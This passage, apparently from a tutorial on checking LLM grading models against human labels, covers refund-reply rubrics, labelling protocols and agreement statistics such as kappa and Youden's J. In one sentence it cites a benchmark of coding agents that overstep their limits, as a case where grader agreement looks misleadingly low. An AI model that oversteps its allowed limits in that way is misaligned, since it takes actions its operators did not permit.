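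The shop can fix this with two changes. First, it rewrites the time-limit criterion so that a reply must give the 30-day limit or a last date, and any date must be 30 days after delivery of the purchase it refers to. Second, it adds a fourth criterion, **right purchase**. A reply passes if every date, amount or statement about eligibility concerns the purchase the customer asked about, and fails if any of them concerns another purchase. The verdict is unknown if the reply gives such a detail but the message and the records don't show which purchase the customer meant. The reply about the jacket now passes on the time limit but fails on the purchase, so it fails overall.

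Separating the two errors is useful because they have different causes. A wrong time limit suggests that the assistant has the wrong policy text, while a wrong purchase suggests a fault in how it looks up orders. A grader that receives only the reply and the policy text could not detect the wrong purchase under any rubric, because the evidence is in the customer's message and the delivery dates.

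No author foresees every such case, so the rubric will probably change again once people start labelling real replies.

### How edits to a rubric change agreement

A rubric that two people can apply may still not suit a model-based grader. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as graders and tested the effect of changing the graders' rubric while keeping the human rubric the same. They used two kinds of material that people had already scored both holistically and analytically. School essays from three assignments had an overall score and separate scores for traits such as organisation and word choice. Responses from five language models to 50 instructions had an overall score from 1 to 5 and answers to yes-or-no questions about whether each part of the instruction had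 been followed.

Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how the grader and the people ordered every pair of essays. Tau is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, adjusted for ties. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Without ties, 0.5 would mean that they ordered 75% of the pairs alike.

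The results on instruction following were:

| What the grader received | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, no examples | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall score, three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Yes-or-no questions, all in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Yes-or-no questions, one call each | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| One call each, plus examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |

Asking all the questions in one call greatly reduced agreement, because both graders then answered "yes" far too often. Adding examples when asking for an overall score increased agreement, but the increase was not statistically significant. The first two rows of the table use people's overall scores and the last three use their yes-or-no answers, so the table does not show that an overall score is the better format.

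On essays, the full set of edits combined separate calls, background from the raters' guidelines, and three sample essays with high, medium and low scores. These edits gave GPT-4o its highest agreement on all 13 combinations of assignment and trait, though the gains ranged from negligible to large. On word choice in the argumentative essays, its tau rose from 0.439 with a single call to 0.554 with the full set. For Llama, separate calls alone did better than a single call in 11 of the 13 cases, but adding the examples and background significantly lowered agreement on three of the five traits in the argumentative essays. GPT-4o gained less consistently from separate calls alone, which were significantly better in six cases and significantly worse in four. Huynh and colleagues added the background and examples together, so it is unclear which helped GPT-4o.

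Their evidence on rubric complexity is weaker. Scoring traits separately compared well with giving one overall score on the assignment with the most complicated holistic rubric, and less well on the other two. This is consistent with graders performing worse when a rubric is complicated, but the three assignments differ in many other ways that could explain the result.

The comparison between trait scores and overall scores used a strict rule under which one essay beats another only if it is at least as good on every trait and better on one. Disagreement on one trait can therefore undo an otherwise clear ranking. On the argumentative essays, GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.437 with people's overall scores, but its trait scores reached only 0.271 to 0.401 under this rule. The rule probably accounts for part of the drop, and the rubrics may account for another part, since the trait scores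 covered spelling and grammar, which raters using the overall rubric were told to ignore.

The study also gives some support to the two-expert test. When all three experts gave a response the same overall score, GPT-4o's tau with them was 0.792. It was 0.559 when two of the three agreed and 0.220 when all three differed. These figures do not prove that a clearer rubric would have raised agreement, because responses that divide experts may be harder to judge, as with the covertly framed requests in *SciIntBench*.

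Letting a language model expand a short criterion into a detailed one can reduce the grader's agreement with people. When Sharma and colleagues tried this, macro F1 fell from between 0.72 and 0.76 to between 0.51 and 0.56. Adding a few short examples to the experts' own wording raised macro F1 by 1 to 3 points. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model's elaborations changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If the human labels came from the original wording, as seems likely, the grader was applying a slightly different standard from the people.

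Giving people and the grader different wording isn't always harmful, since Huynh and colleagues' edits helped GPT-4o. But their additions came from guidelines and scored essays that people had produced, while the expanded criteria came from a model. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that repairing passages several models had identified as vague raised the models' agreement with one another but not with people. A model can still draft criteria, as long as an expert checks that each one means what the shop intended and people label using the final text.

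### Whether to split the criteria

Anthropic advises writing a clear rubric for each dimension of a task and giving each dimension to a separate grader. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, argues that an overall score forces the grader to weigh many things at once, while a verdict on one criterion is a simpler task. Separate calls should also prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the verdicts on the others. Anthropic bases its advice on experience and reports no experiment comparing the two approaches.

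Dev and colleagues at RAND did compare them and reached nearly the opposite recommendation. They tested five methods on four benchmarks that experts had scored: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, and 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The plainest method put the whole rubric in a single prompt. Another split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, and a third graded a list of required items one call at a time. In the remaining two, a model rewrote the rubric, or a program called DSPy searched automatically for a better prompt. Dev and colleagues measured the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale, so lower is better. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the errors were:

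| Benchmark | Single rubric | Split criteria or items | Rubric rewritten by a model | Automatically optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or close to best on all four benchmarks. Splitting it made little difference on the essays but more than doubled the error on harmful requests and DNA orders. Automatic optimisation did worst on three of the four benchmarks. On the DNA orders, four of the five models had identical error after optimisation, which suggests that the new prompts had stopped them from distinguishing good logs from bad ones. Dev and colleagues think the optimiser had fitted its prompts too closely to the synthetic examples it trained on.

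The headline result, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error with the single rubric, comes from a comparison with weaker graders, GPT-4.1 nano and an open model called Prometheus, which also used a single rubric. The reduction therefore mostly measures the benefit of a better model. The table's comparison between methods provides the evidence about rubric format.

That comparison is also a narrow test of Anthropic's advice. For the essays and the harmful requests, OpenAI's o4-mini generated the sub-criteria, and the researchers fitted the weights to 85 synthetic examples. A person reviewed the result and changed nothing. This is quite different from a designer writing four criteria from knowledge of the refund policy and requiring all four to pass. The poor results may come from the generated criteria or the fitted weights rather than from splitting itself.

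The effect of grading one item at a time also depends on the model. On the biology answers, it lowered the error of all three smaller models, most clearly for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. It slightly raised the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance, but Dev and colleagues' explanation that only smaller models struggle with many criteria in one prompt is plausible.

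The choice of metric can also change the conclusion. A grader that scores every essay exactly one point too low has a perfect Kendall's tau, because the ranking is unchanged, but it has a large average error. The same edit could therefore look like an improvement in Huynh and colleagues' study and a failure in Dev and colleagues'. The shop needs to know how many correct replies the grader fails and how many wrong ones it passes, and neither metric measures this.

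Part of the dispute comes from confusing whether each criterion gets its own verdict with whether it gets its own call. A designer can ask for separate verdicts on all the criteria in a single call. Rao and Callison-Burch isolated the effect of separate calls with newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model graded nine sets of outputs twice with identical criteria, once with one criterion per call and once with the whole rubric in one call, and returned a verdict on every criterion both times.

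In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the two methods' accuracy was within about 5 points, and 7 were inconclusive. The other four showed a clear difference. Grading all the criteria in a single call raised accuracy by about 6 points for Luna and Gemini on essays by language learners, but lowered it by 5.3 points for Luna on answers to everyday questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on chatbot replies. With Luna and Gemini, one call per criterion cost about 1.8 times as much as a single call. The collapse that Huynh and colleagues saw when GPT-4o and Llama answered all the questions at once did not recur, perhaps because the models are newer, although the tasks and the metric also differ.

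Accuracy was similar across formats, but some verdicts differed. Luna gave a different verdict on 24% of the items when the format changed, DeepSeek on 23% and Gemini on 12%. Some of that is ordinary variation, since repeating the same whole-rubric requests on a sample changed 7 to 14% of verdicts. A team that switches format should still expect to measure its grader's error rates again.

A reasonable starting point for the refund rubric is a single call that returns a separate verdict on each of the four criteria. This shows which criterion failed and costs less than four calls. The shop can then grade the same human-labelled replies with one overall verdict under the same rubric, and again with one call per criterion. The model, wording, examples and supporting records should stay the same, or the shop will not know what caused a difference. It should apply its rule for combining verdicts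 before comparing the results, because a format that does better on each criterion can do worse when all four have to pass.

The result may well be inconclusive, because people failed only 40 of the shop's 200 labelled replies. Suppose separate calls catch six wrong replies that the single call misses, and the single call catches two that separate calls miss. Specificity rises from 0.50 to 0.60 with separate calls, but if the two formats were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to two would still occur about 29% of the time. The shop could label more failed replies, or keep the cheaper format until it has better evidence. Either way, it should make the final check on held-out labels, which are human labels it has not used to revise the rubric or pick the format.

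## Collecting the human labels

The human labels are the standard for measuring the grader, so every mistake in them counts as a mistake by the grader. Label errors distort specificity most, because it is calculated from few replies. Suppose that, in the calibration set of 200 replies, a hurried labeller had wrongly failed 8 of the 152 correct replies that the grader passed. The set would then contain 48 failures instead of 40, the grader would still have caught only 20, and its specificity would appear to be 0.42 instead of 0.50.

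### Who labels, and what they can see

A competent labeller can apply every criterion without guessing. For refund replies, the labeller must be able to read the policy and the order records and count 30 days from a delivery date, but doesn't need long experience on the support team. For medical advice, the labeller should be a physician, preferably from the right specialty. The shop can test candidates on a dozen replies whose verdicts its experts already agree on.

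Competence can also vary by criterion. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners grade outputs with EvalGen, a prototype tool for building automatic checks. Five of them did not trust their own grades on some criteria. A word limit, for example, is hard to judge by eye, but a few lines of code can check it easily. The shop could likewise have a program calculate the last refund date for each purchase and give it to the labellers with the records.

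Labellers need the same rubric and records as the grader, and should give a separate verdict on each criterion. In the EvalGen study, participants instead gave each output a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and three of the nine found it hard to keep every criterion in mind.

Labellers should work separately and discuss the replies only after recording their verdicts. Otherwise two labellers may agree only because one followed the other, and the second label then adds no independent evidence. The rubric's author is a poor choice for the final labels, because the author remembers what a vague phrase was meant to cover, while the grader has only the rubric's text.

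The shop should also hide the grader's verdict from labellers. A grader often gives a plausible explanation for a wrong verdict, and a labeller who reads it may accept the verdict. If labellers did so for 5 of the 20 wrong replies that the grader passed, they would record 35 failures instead of 40, and the grader's specificity would rise to 20/35, or 0.57, although the grader had not improved. When the shop compares two assistants, it should also remove their names and shuffle the replies, so that a labeller who expects the new version to be better cannot favour it in doubtful cases.

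### Which replies to label

The shop drew its 200 replies at random, so the rates it measured on them are estimates for everything the assistant wrote in that period. This holds only if people label all 200. If they skip the long or confusing ones, the estimates no longer cover replies like those.

A random draw is an inefficient way to find failures, because four labels in five go to correct replies. The shop could add wrong replies from a source such as customer complaints. Suppose it finds 60, and the grader fails 45 of them. Mixing these into the random sample lowers the human pass rate from 80% to 160 out of 260, or 62%, which is not the assistant's real pass rate. Specificity rises to 65 out of 100, because customers complain about errors they can notice, which may also be easier for the grader to catch.

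The shop should therefore record how each labelled reply entered the set. It should estimate the pass rate from the random replies alone. The complaints help show which errors the grader misses, but the shop should include them in the specificity estimate only if they resemble ordinary failures.

Looking for extra wrong replies among those the grader failed would find many (20 of 28 were wrong in the random sample), but it would inflate the measured specificity, because the grader has by definition caught every wrong reply found this way. Suppose people label 100 replies that the grader failed and 100 that it passed. At the rates in the random sample, they would find about 71 wrong replies in the first group and 12 in the second. Simple counting would give a specificity of 71/83, or 0.86.

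The shop can correct this figure because it knows how common each verdict is. The grader fails 14% of all replies and passes 86%. Wrong replies that it fails make up 0.14 × 0.714, or 10%, of all replies, and wrong replies that it passes make up 0.86 × 0.116, also 10%. The corrected specificity is therefore 0.50. The correction also requires a record of which group each label came from.

### How many labels

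The precision of specificity depends on the number of replies that people failed. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for a share *p* observed in *n* cases:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For the refund grader, *p* is 0.50 and *n* is 40. If the specificity stayed at 0.50 and the shop labelled more replies, the intervals would be:

| Failed replies | 95% interval for specificity | Random replies to label |
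|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 500 |
| 200 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 1,000 |

With 40 failures, the shop cannot tell whether its grader catches a third of wrong replies or two-thirds. Sensitivity is already much more precise, at 0.90 to 0.97, because the shop estimated it from 160 replies. The uncertainty about how many wrong replies the grader catches also widens the interval around any score the shop corrects with these two rates.

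Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many failures. At two minutes a reply, going from 40 failures to 100 would take one labeller another 10 hours. Going from 100 to 200 would take nearly 17 more hours and narrow the interval by only about 3 points at each end. Labelling takes longer as the assistant improves, because an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time has to produce about 2,000 replies to yield 100 failures. It takes longer still when the labellers are specialists. For *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese medical benchmark, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) budgeted 15 minutes for each physician to review one consultation and grade a response to it.

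The Wilson interval treats each case as separate evidence. The shop's four criteria produce 800 verdicts on 200 replies, but a confusing reply can cause grader errors on several criteria at once, so these verdicts provide less information than verdicts on 800 different replies. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, had 1,296 verdicts on 159 responses. To get an interval for the grader's agreement with physicians, they drew 159 responses at random, allowing repeats, and kept all the verdicts on each. They recalculated the agreement, repeated this procedure 5,000 times, and took the middle 95% of the results. If several of the shop's replies come from one conversation, the shop should draw whole conversations in the same way.

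### Pilot, revise, freeze, check

The first labels are mainly for testing the rubric. The shop might begin with a pilot of 40 replies that two people label separately. The pilot works better with plenty of wrong and borderline replies, and a random 40 would contain only about eight failures. The sample need not be random, because nobody will estimate a rate from it.

The two labellers then go through their disagreements as in the two-expert test. If the wording or a missing record caused a disagreement, the author fixes it. After a fix, both labellers relabel the pilot, because the old labels apply to the old version. They also need to label a fresh batch, since they will remember their decisions on the first. Once the disagreements on a fresh batch are mostly slips, further rewriting is unlikely to help much. Meanwhile, the shop can use the pilot labels to improve the grader's prompt.

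The shop then freezes the rubric, the rule for combining verdicts, and the grader's model, prompt and settings until the final check is over. Zhao and colleagues fixed their criteria, weights, prompts and grading procedure on 1 May 2026, before they evaluated any model. People then label the held-out replies under the frozen rubric, without discussing them, and the shop compares the grader with those labels once. It can use the 200 random replies for this if it has kept them out of the revisions. If it has already used them to choose between one call and four, it needs to draw a new random sample.

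Using the same labels for revision and for the final check makes the grader look better than it is, because some of any apparent improvement is luck. Suppose the shop tries ten prompts on the same 40 failed replies, and all ten really have a specificity of 0.50. The measured values will typically be several points above or below 0.50. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 0.62 on average, but its specificity on new replies will still be about 0.50. More labels reduce this inflation, and with 200 failed replies the best of ten would score about 0.55. Prompts for the same model tend to share errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller. Copying labelled replies into the prompt as examples is worse if they stay in the test set, because the prompt then contains the answers.

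EvalGen wrote several versions of each check, selected those that best matched the user's grades, and then reported how well they matched those same grades, which can inflate the agreement. Some participants had given only about ten grades. Hisada and colleagues likewise compared nine grader configurations on one set of physician labels and reported the winner's agreement from that set. The inflation there is probably slight, since the top four configurations were within 0.005 of one another on the main measure.

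If the grader does badly in the final check, the shop can study the errors and revise the prompt. The held-out labels then become revision labels, so the next final check needs new ones.

### When a labeller's standard changes

A labeller may fail a reply in the afternoon that they would have passed in the morning. They may have been inattentive, or they may have learned something from the replies in between. Shankar and colleagues call the second case criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading.

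In their study, a language model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require this only of most entities. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike", a question that came up only while reading the outputs. Several participants changed earlier grades.

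Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before reading outputs. Their study of nine people working on one task for about an hour is good evidence that first drafts change, but the sessions were too short to show whether the changes eventually stop. Later evidence suggests that such changes can become rare. Physicians grading responses for JHealthBench-L asked for changes to only 65 of 1,020 criteria. However, a specialist had already revised those criteria, and the physicians' task included looking for faults in them, so this rate is not directly comparable with the rate in the earlier study.

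Drift and error need different fixes. To tell them apart, the shop can return the reply and the rubric to the labeller and ask which words decided the verdict. If the labeller finds that the rubric already covered the case, the label was a mistake, and only that label has to change. If the labeller can defend both verdicts under the current wording, the rubric has a gap. The author then has to choose a rule, and people must relabel every reply it could affect, including the ones they agreed on.

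Having labellers regrade some early replies near the end of a batch helps to detect drift they haven't noticed. Scattered changes in both directions suggest inattention, while changes in one direction on one criterion suggest that the labeller's standard for that criterion has shifted.

When their standards drift, labellers may try to hide it by matching their earlier grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, for this reason alone. Labellers therefore need an easy way to flag a criterion and move on.

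Drift is not always an improvement. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule were adapting it to what the model could do. A labeller who has read fifty replies containing "about a month" may start to pass them, even though they are as misleading as before. The author should accept a new reading only if it serves the customer better than the old one.

### Settling disagreements

Adjudication resolves disagreements that remain between two labellers under the frozen rubric. Either a third person decides, or the group discusses the reply until it reaches a verdict. This suits the refund question, because rechecking the policy and the records usually settles the answer. It also produces the single verdict per reply that sensitivity and specificity require. However, the result depends on the adjudicator, and a confident senior colleague may win an argument that the rubric doesn't support.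 The final verdict also doesn't show whether the labellers initially disagreed.

A majority vote of three people is faster and lets no single person decide the label. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. But labellers often make the same mistake, and then voting does not help. A two-to-one vote also counts the same as a unanimous one, even when the dissenter was the only one to notice an error such as a wrong delivery date.

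With several criteria, the result can depend on whether the labellers vote on each criterion or on the reply as a whole. Suppose Anna fails a reply only on the time limit, Ben fails it only on the exclusions, and Carla passes it on everything. If they vote on each criterion, the reply passes because every criterion has a majority for a pass. If they vote on the whole reply, it fails by two votes to one. The shop should choose between these methods before labelling starts, and send cases where they disagree to an adjudicator.

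The shop can also keep every label, recording for example that two of three people passed a reply. This preserves information that the other methods discard, and is worth doing even when an adjudicated verdict is the official one. But the separate labels alone don't provide a single standard for counting the grader's errors. Three labels are also only a rough guide to what a larger group would think, and a split may come from carelessness as easily as from a difference of opinion.

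A fixed number of labels can be spread over more replies or used to have more people label each reply. With 600 labels, the shop can have three people each read the same 200 replies, including about 40 failures, or have one person read 600 replies, including about 120 failures. If labellers rarely make mistakes, the larger sample is more useful, and a second person can label part of it to check that mistakes are rare.

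Whichever method the shop uses, it should have someone recheck a random sample of the replies on which the grader and the human labellers agree, as well as those on which they disagree, without knowing which are which. If only the disagreements are rechecked, any label that changes will move towards the grader's verdict, so measured agreement can only rise, and errors that the labellers and the grader share will stay hidden.

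### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Some outputs have no single correct verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. The wording may be ambiguous, or informed people may disagree on principle. Judging whether a reply to an angry customer is tactful is often such a task.

Most evaluators use forced choice, in which a labeller has to pick one verdict. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with asking for a response set, meaning every verdict the labeller considers reasonable. Under forced choice, a labeller who considers both pass and fail reasonable still has to pick one. People and graders may make this choice differently, so a cautious labeller may fail a borderline reply that the grader passes, although each would have accepted either verdict.

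In the shop's data, this would look like a grader error. The grader passed 20 of the 40 replies that people failed, a specificity of 0.50. If labellers had thought either verdict reasonable for 10 of those 20, and had been sure about all the others, only 30 replies would clearly deserve to fail. The grader failed 20 of those 30, so its specificity would be 0.67.

Guerdan and colleagues express the problem as an equation:

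**O** = **F** × **E** × **θ**

For each output, **θ** is the share of labellers who would give each response set if they were careful. **E** contains the probabilities that inattention turns one response set into another, and **F** the probabilities that a labeller with a given response set picks each single verdict. Together they determine **O**, the share of labellers who choose each verdict, which is all the evaluator observes. Many combinations of **θ**, **E** and **F** produce the same **O**. If six labellers in ten choose "fail", all six may think a pass would be wrong, or four of the six may have been willing to accept either verdict.

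The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. Graders chosen for their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than graders chosen using response sets. Performance meant making the same decisions as people about which outputs to block, or correctly estimating how many outputs had some property.

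The 31% is a maximum, and it depends on assumptions about the human response sets. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate those sets over a range of values. They could measure the graders' response sets directly, and these varied widely across models. When a grader chose the negative verdict on a summary's fluency, the estimated probability that it would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

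Their first recommendation is to tell labellers what to do when two verdicts both seem right, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe". The shop has a simpler remedy for its refund rubric because it sets the policy and can rule on each borderline wording, as it did with "about a month".

A ruling of this kind may not be possible for tact, so the shop could ask labellers to mark every verdict they would accept. This takes more thought per reply, but it may not be needed for the whole set. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of label on 100 outputs recovered most of the benefit.

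### Two physician protocols

Two medical benchmarks from 2026 show how researchers make these choices when expert time is scarce. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 consultations from HealthBench to Japanese medicine and collected physician labels to choose a grader. Zhao and colleagues built a Chinese-language benchmark of 1,536 items and used physician labels to check a grader they had already built.

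| | Hisada and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Labellers** | Two physicians per case, neither of whom had created that case | Three chief physicians |
| **Role in the rubric** | Reviewed and revised it while labelling | None |
| **Sample** | 77 cases, chosen to cover several specialties and levels of revision | 159 items, three at random from each of 53 conditions |
| **Verdicts** | 997 | 1,296 |
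| **Author of the responses** | One of three models for each case | One model |
| **Disagreements** | The study's authors, including physicians, decided | Majority vote |

Hisada and colleagues combined the labelling with the rubric review so that physicians had to read each case only once. As Hisada and colleagues acknowledge, the labels therefore come from people who were still changing the criteria, not from a separate panel applying a finished rubric. It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the grader's measured agreement. The physicians may have labelled by what they wanted a criterion to mean, or reworded the criterion to fit their verdict.

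The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria that were worded the same for both, so the standard for about a quarter of these criteria is the authors' adjudication. One strength of the set is that it has several hundred examples of each verdict, with 48% of the verdicts being "met".

Zhao and colleagues used three physicians who had not helped to write the rubric and could not see one another's verdicts or the grader's. The grader received the same inputs as the physicians. This is much closer to the held-out check that the shop needs. The researchers sampled equally from each condition, which ensured that rare conditions were included but gave them as much weight as common ones, so the overall agreement does not estimate agreement on the whole benchmark. The physicians labelled only items built from real laboratory reports. The grader also scored 852 simpler scenarios, which account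 for about half of the benchmark's points, and nobody checked those scores.

Both groups then used their grader on models whose responses the physicians had not labelled. Zhao and colleagues scored ten models after checking the grader on one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hisada and colleagues scored 18, none of which had written any of the labelled responses. A grader's error rates can change depending on which model wrote the text, so a few dozen labelled responses from each of several models would have been a stronger basis for comparing models than the same number from one.

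## Measuring agreement between grader and humans

Once people have labelled the replies, the shop can compare their verdicts with the grader's. Of the 200 random replies, people and the grader both passed 152 and both failed 20. The grader passed another 20 that people failed, and failed 8 that people passed. Several statistics reduce these counts to one number, but they weight the two kinds of error differently and adjust for chance agreement in different ways, so a grader can score well on one and poorly on another.

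### Four statistics on the same replies

Raw agreement is the share of replies on which the two verdicts match:

raw agreement = (both pass + both fail) / all replies = (152 + 20) / 200 = 0.86

Some of those matches would occur even if the grader had never read the replies. If it had passed 86% of them at random, while people passed 80%, both would have passed 0.86 × 0.80 = 0.688 of the replies and both would have failed 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.028. They would have agreed on 0.716 of the replies by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement *p*ₒ exceeds this chance agreement *p*ₑ, as a share of the most by which it could:

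kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716) = 0.51

Kappa is always lower than raw agreement unless agreement is perfect, as the University of York's statistics page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* proves. The difference is *p*ₑ(1 − *p*ₒ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), or 0.35 here.

Macro F1 scores each verdict separately and then averages the two scores. The F1 score for a verdict is twice the number of replies to which both gave it, divided by the number to which the grader gave it plus the number to which people gave it:

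F1 for passes = 2 × 152 / (172 + 160) = 0.92

F1 for fails = 2 × 20 / (28 + 40) = 0.59

macro F1 = (0.92 + 0.59) / 2 = 0.75

The refund grader's Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 0.45. Some researchers instead report balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or (J + 1) / 2. Here it is 0.725. The two measures always rank graders in the same order.

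Suppose the shop replaced its grader with a program that passes every reply. It would agree with the human labels on the 160 replies people passed and on none of the 40 they failed.

| | Refund grader | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw agreement** | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.51 | 0 |
| **Macro F1** | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| **Youden's J** | 0.45 | 0 |

The program that passes everything is useless, yet its raw agreement is only 6 points lower. When the classes are unequal, a grader can get most of its agreement from the common class, so raw agreement means little without the figure for a grader that always gives the common verdict. Kappa and J include that comparison, since both are 0 for any grader whose verdicts are unrelated to people's. Macro F1 varies among such graders. It is 0.44 for the program, but would be about 0.50 for one that passed 80% of replies at random.

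Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely in practice, though chance is not always the reason. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders on human preferences from MT-Bench and found raw agreement of about 85% but a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they say is higher when the labels are balanced. In fact, chance agreement is lowest when the labels are balanced. If two raters each chose either answer half the time, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

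A more likely cause is that their raw agreement leaves out the items that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. On RewardBench, every item has one preferred answer and chance agreement is about 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 had raw agreement of 0.943 and a kappa of 0.879 there, almost exactly what the formula predicts. Raw agreement and kappa can be compared only if they are calculated on the same items.

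### Why kappa falls when failures are rare

Suppose the assistant changes while the grader's sensitivity stays at 0.95 and its specificity at 0.50. The statistics would be:

| People pass | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 86.0% | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 92.8% | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 98% | 94.1% | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

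As wrong replies become rare, raw agreement rises and kappa falls, although the grader is no better or worse at recognising either kind of reply. The reason becomes clear when kappa is written in terms of J, the true pass rate π and the grader's pass rate *q*:

kappa = 2π(1 − π)J / [π(1 − *q*) + (1 − π)*q*]

As π approaches 1, the top of the fraction shrinks towards zero. The bottom shrinks only to 1 minus the sensitivity, which is 0.05, because the grader still fails 5% of the correct replies.

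The fall in kappa reflects a real drop in how often a fail verdict is right. If people pass 98% of 1,000 replies, the grader fails 10 of the 20 wrong ones and 49 of the 980 correct ones. Only one in six of its fail verdicts is then right, compared with five in seven at an 80% pass rate. This should matter to a shop that acts on those verdicts, but it doesn't mean that the grader itself has become worse.

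Researchers call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the prevalence paradox, and sometimes use it to explain away a poor result. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports that several graders had kappas near or below zero on some kinds of violation. It attributes these low kappas largely to the paradox, because those violations were rare and raw agreement was high. It also reports that disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs.

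Kappa can be low because violations are rare, but a grader that finds none of them also has high raw agreement and a kappa near zero. If 4 of 200 replies are wrong and the grader fails 4 others instead, it agrees with people on 96% of replies but has a kappa of −0.02. The low kappa is fair here because the grader missed every wrong reply. Counting how many of the rare cases the grader caught shows whether kappa is low because violations are rare or because the grader misses them.

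Other researchers switch to statistics that stay high when one class dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and instead reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa) is 2 × raw agreement − 1 when there are two possible verdicts. Gwet's AC1 uses kappa's formula but sets chance agreement at 2*m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average of the two raters' pass rates.

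The refund grader has a PABAK of 0.72 and an AC1 of 0.80, while the program that passes everything gets 0.60 and 0.76. These alternatives avoid the paradox, but they give fairly high scores to a grader that ignores the rare class, so they are a poor choice for a shop that wants to find wrong replies.

Kappa and AC1 can even move in opposite directions on the same data. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compared four AI systems that read companies' annual filings for terms in their debt agreements. Changing the rule for which documents counted raised kappa in all six pairs of systems, by 0.008 to 0.016, but lowered AC1 in all six, by 0.004 to 0.009. The new rule brought the two classes closer to equal in size, which lowers chance agreement under kappa and raises it under AC1. The changes are small, but a team reporting only kappa would have drawn the opposite conclusion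 from one reporting only AC1.

### Scores on a scale

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. If the shop also rated the tone of its replies from 1 to 5, a grader that gave 4 where people gave 5 would lose as much as one that gave 1. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two scores. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that distance, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

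Correlation measures something different, namely whether one set of scores rises and falls with the other. Pearson's *r* measures how closely the scores follow a straight line:

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

where *x* and *y* are the human and grader scores for a reply, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their averages. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the scores. Like Kendall's tau, it depends only on their order.

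Suppose the grader scores every reply exactly one point too high:

| | People | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Reply 1** | 1 | 2 |
| **Reply 2** | 2 | 3 |
| **Reply 3** | 3 | 4 |
| **Reply 4** | 4 | 5 |

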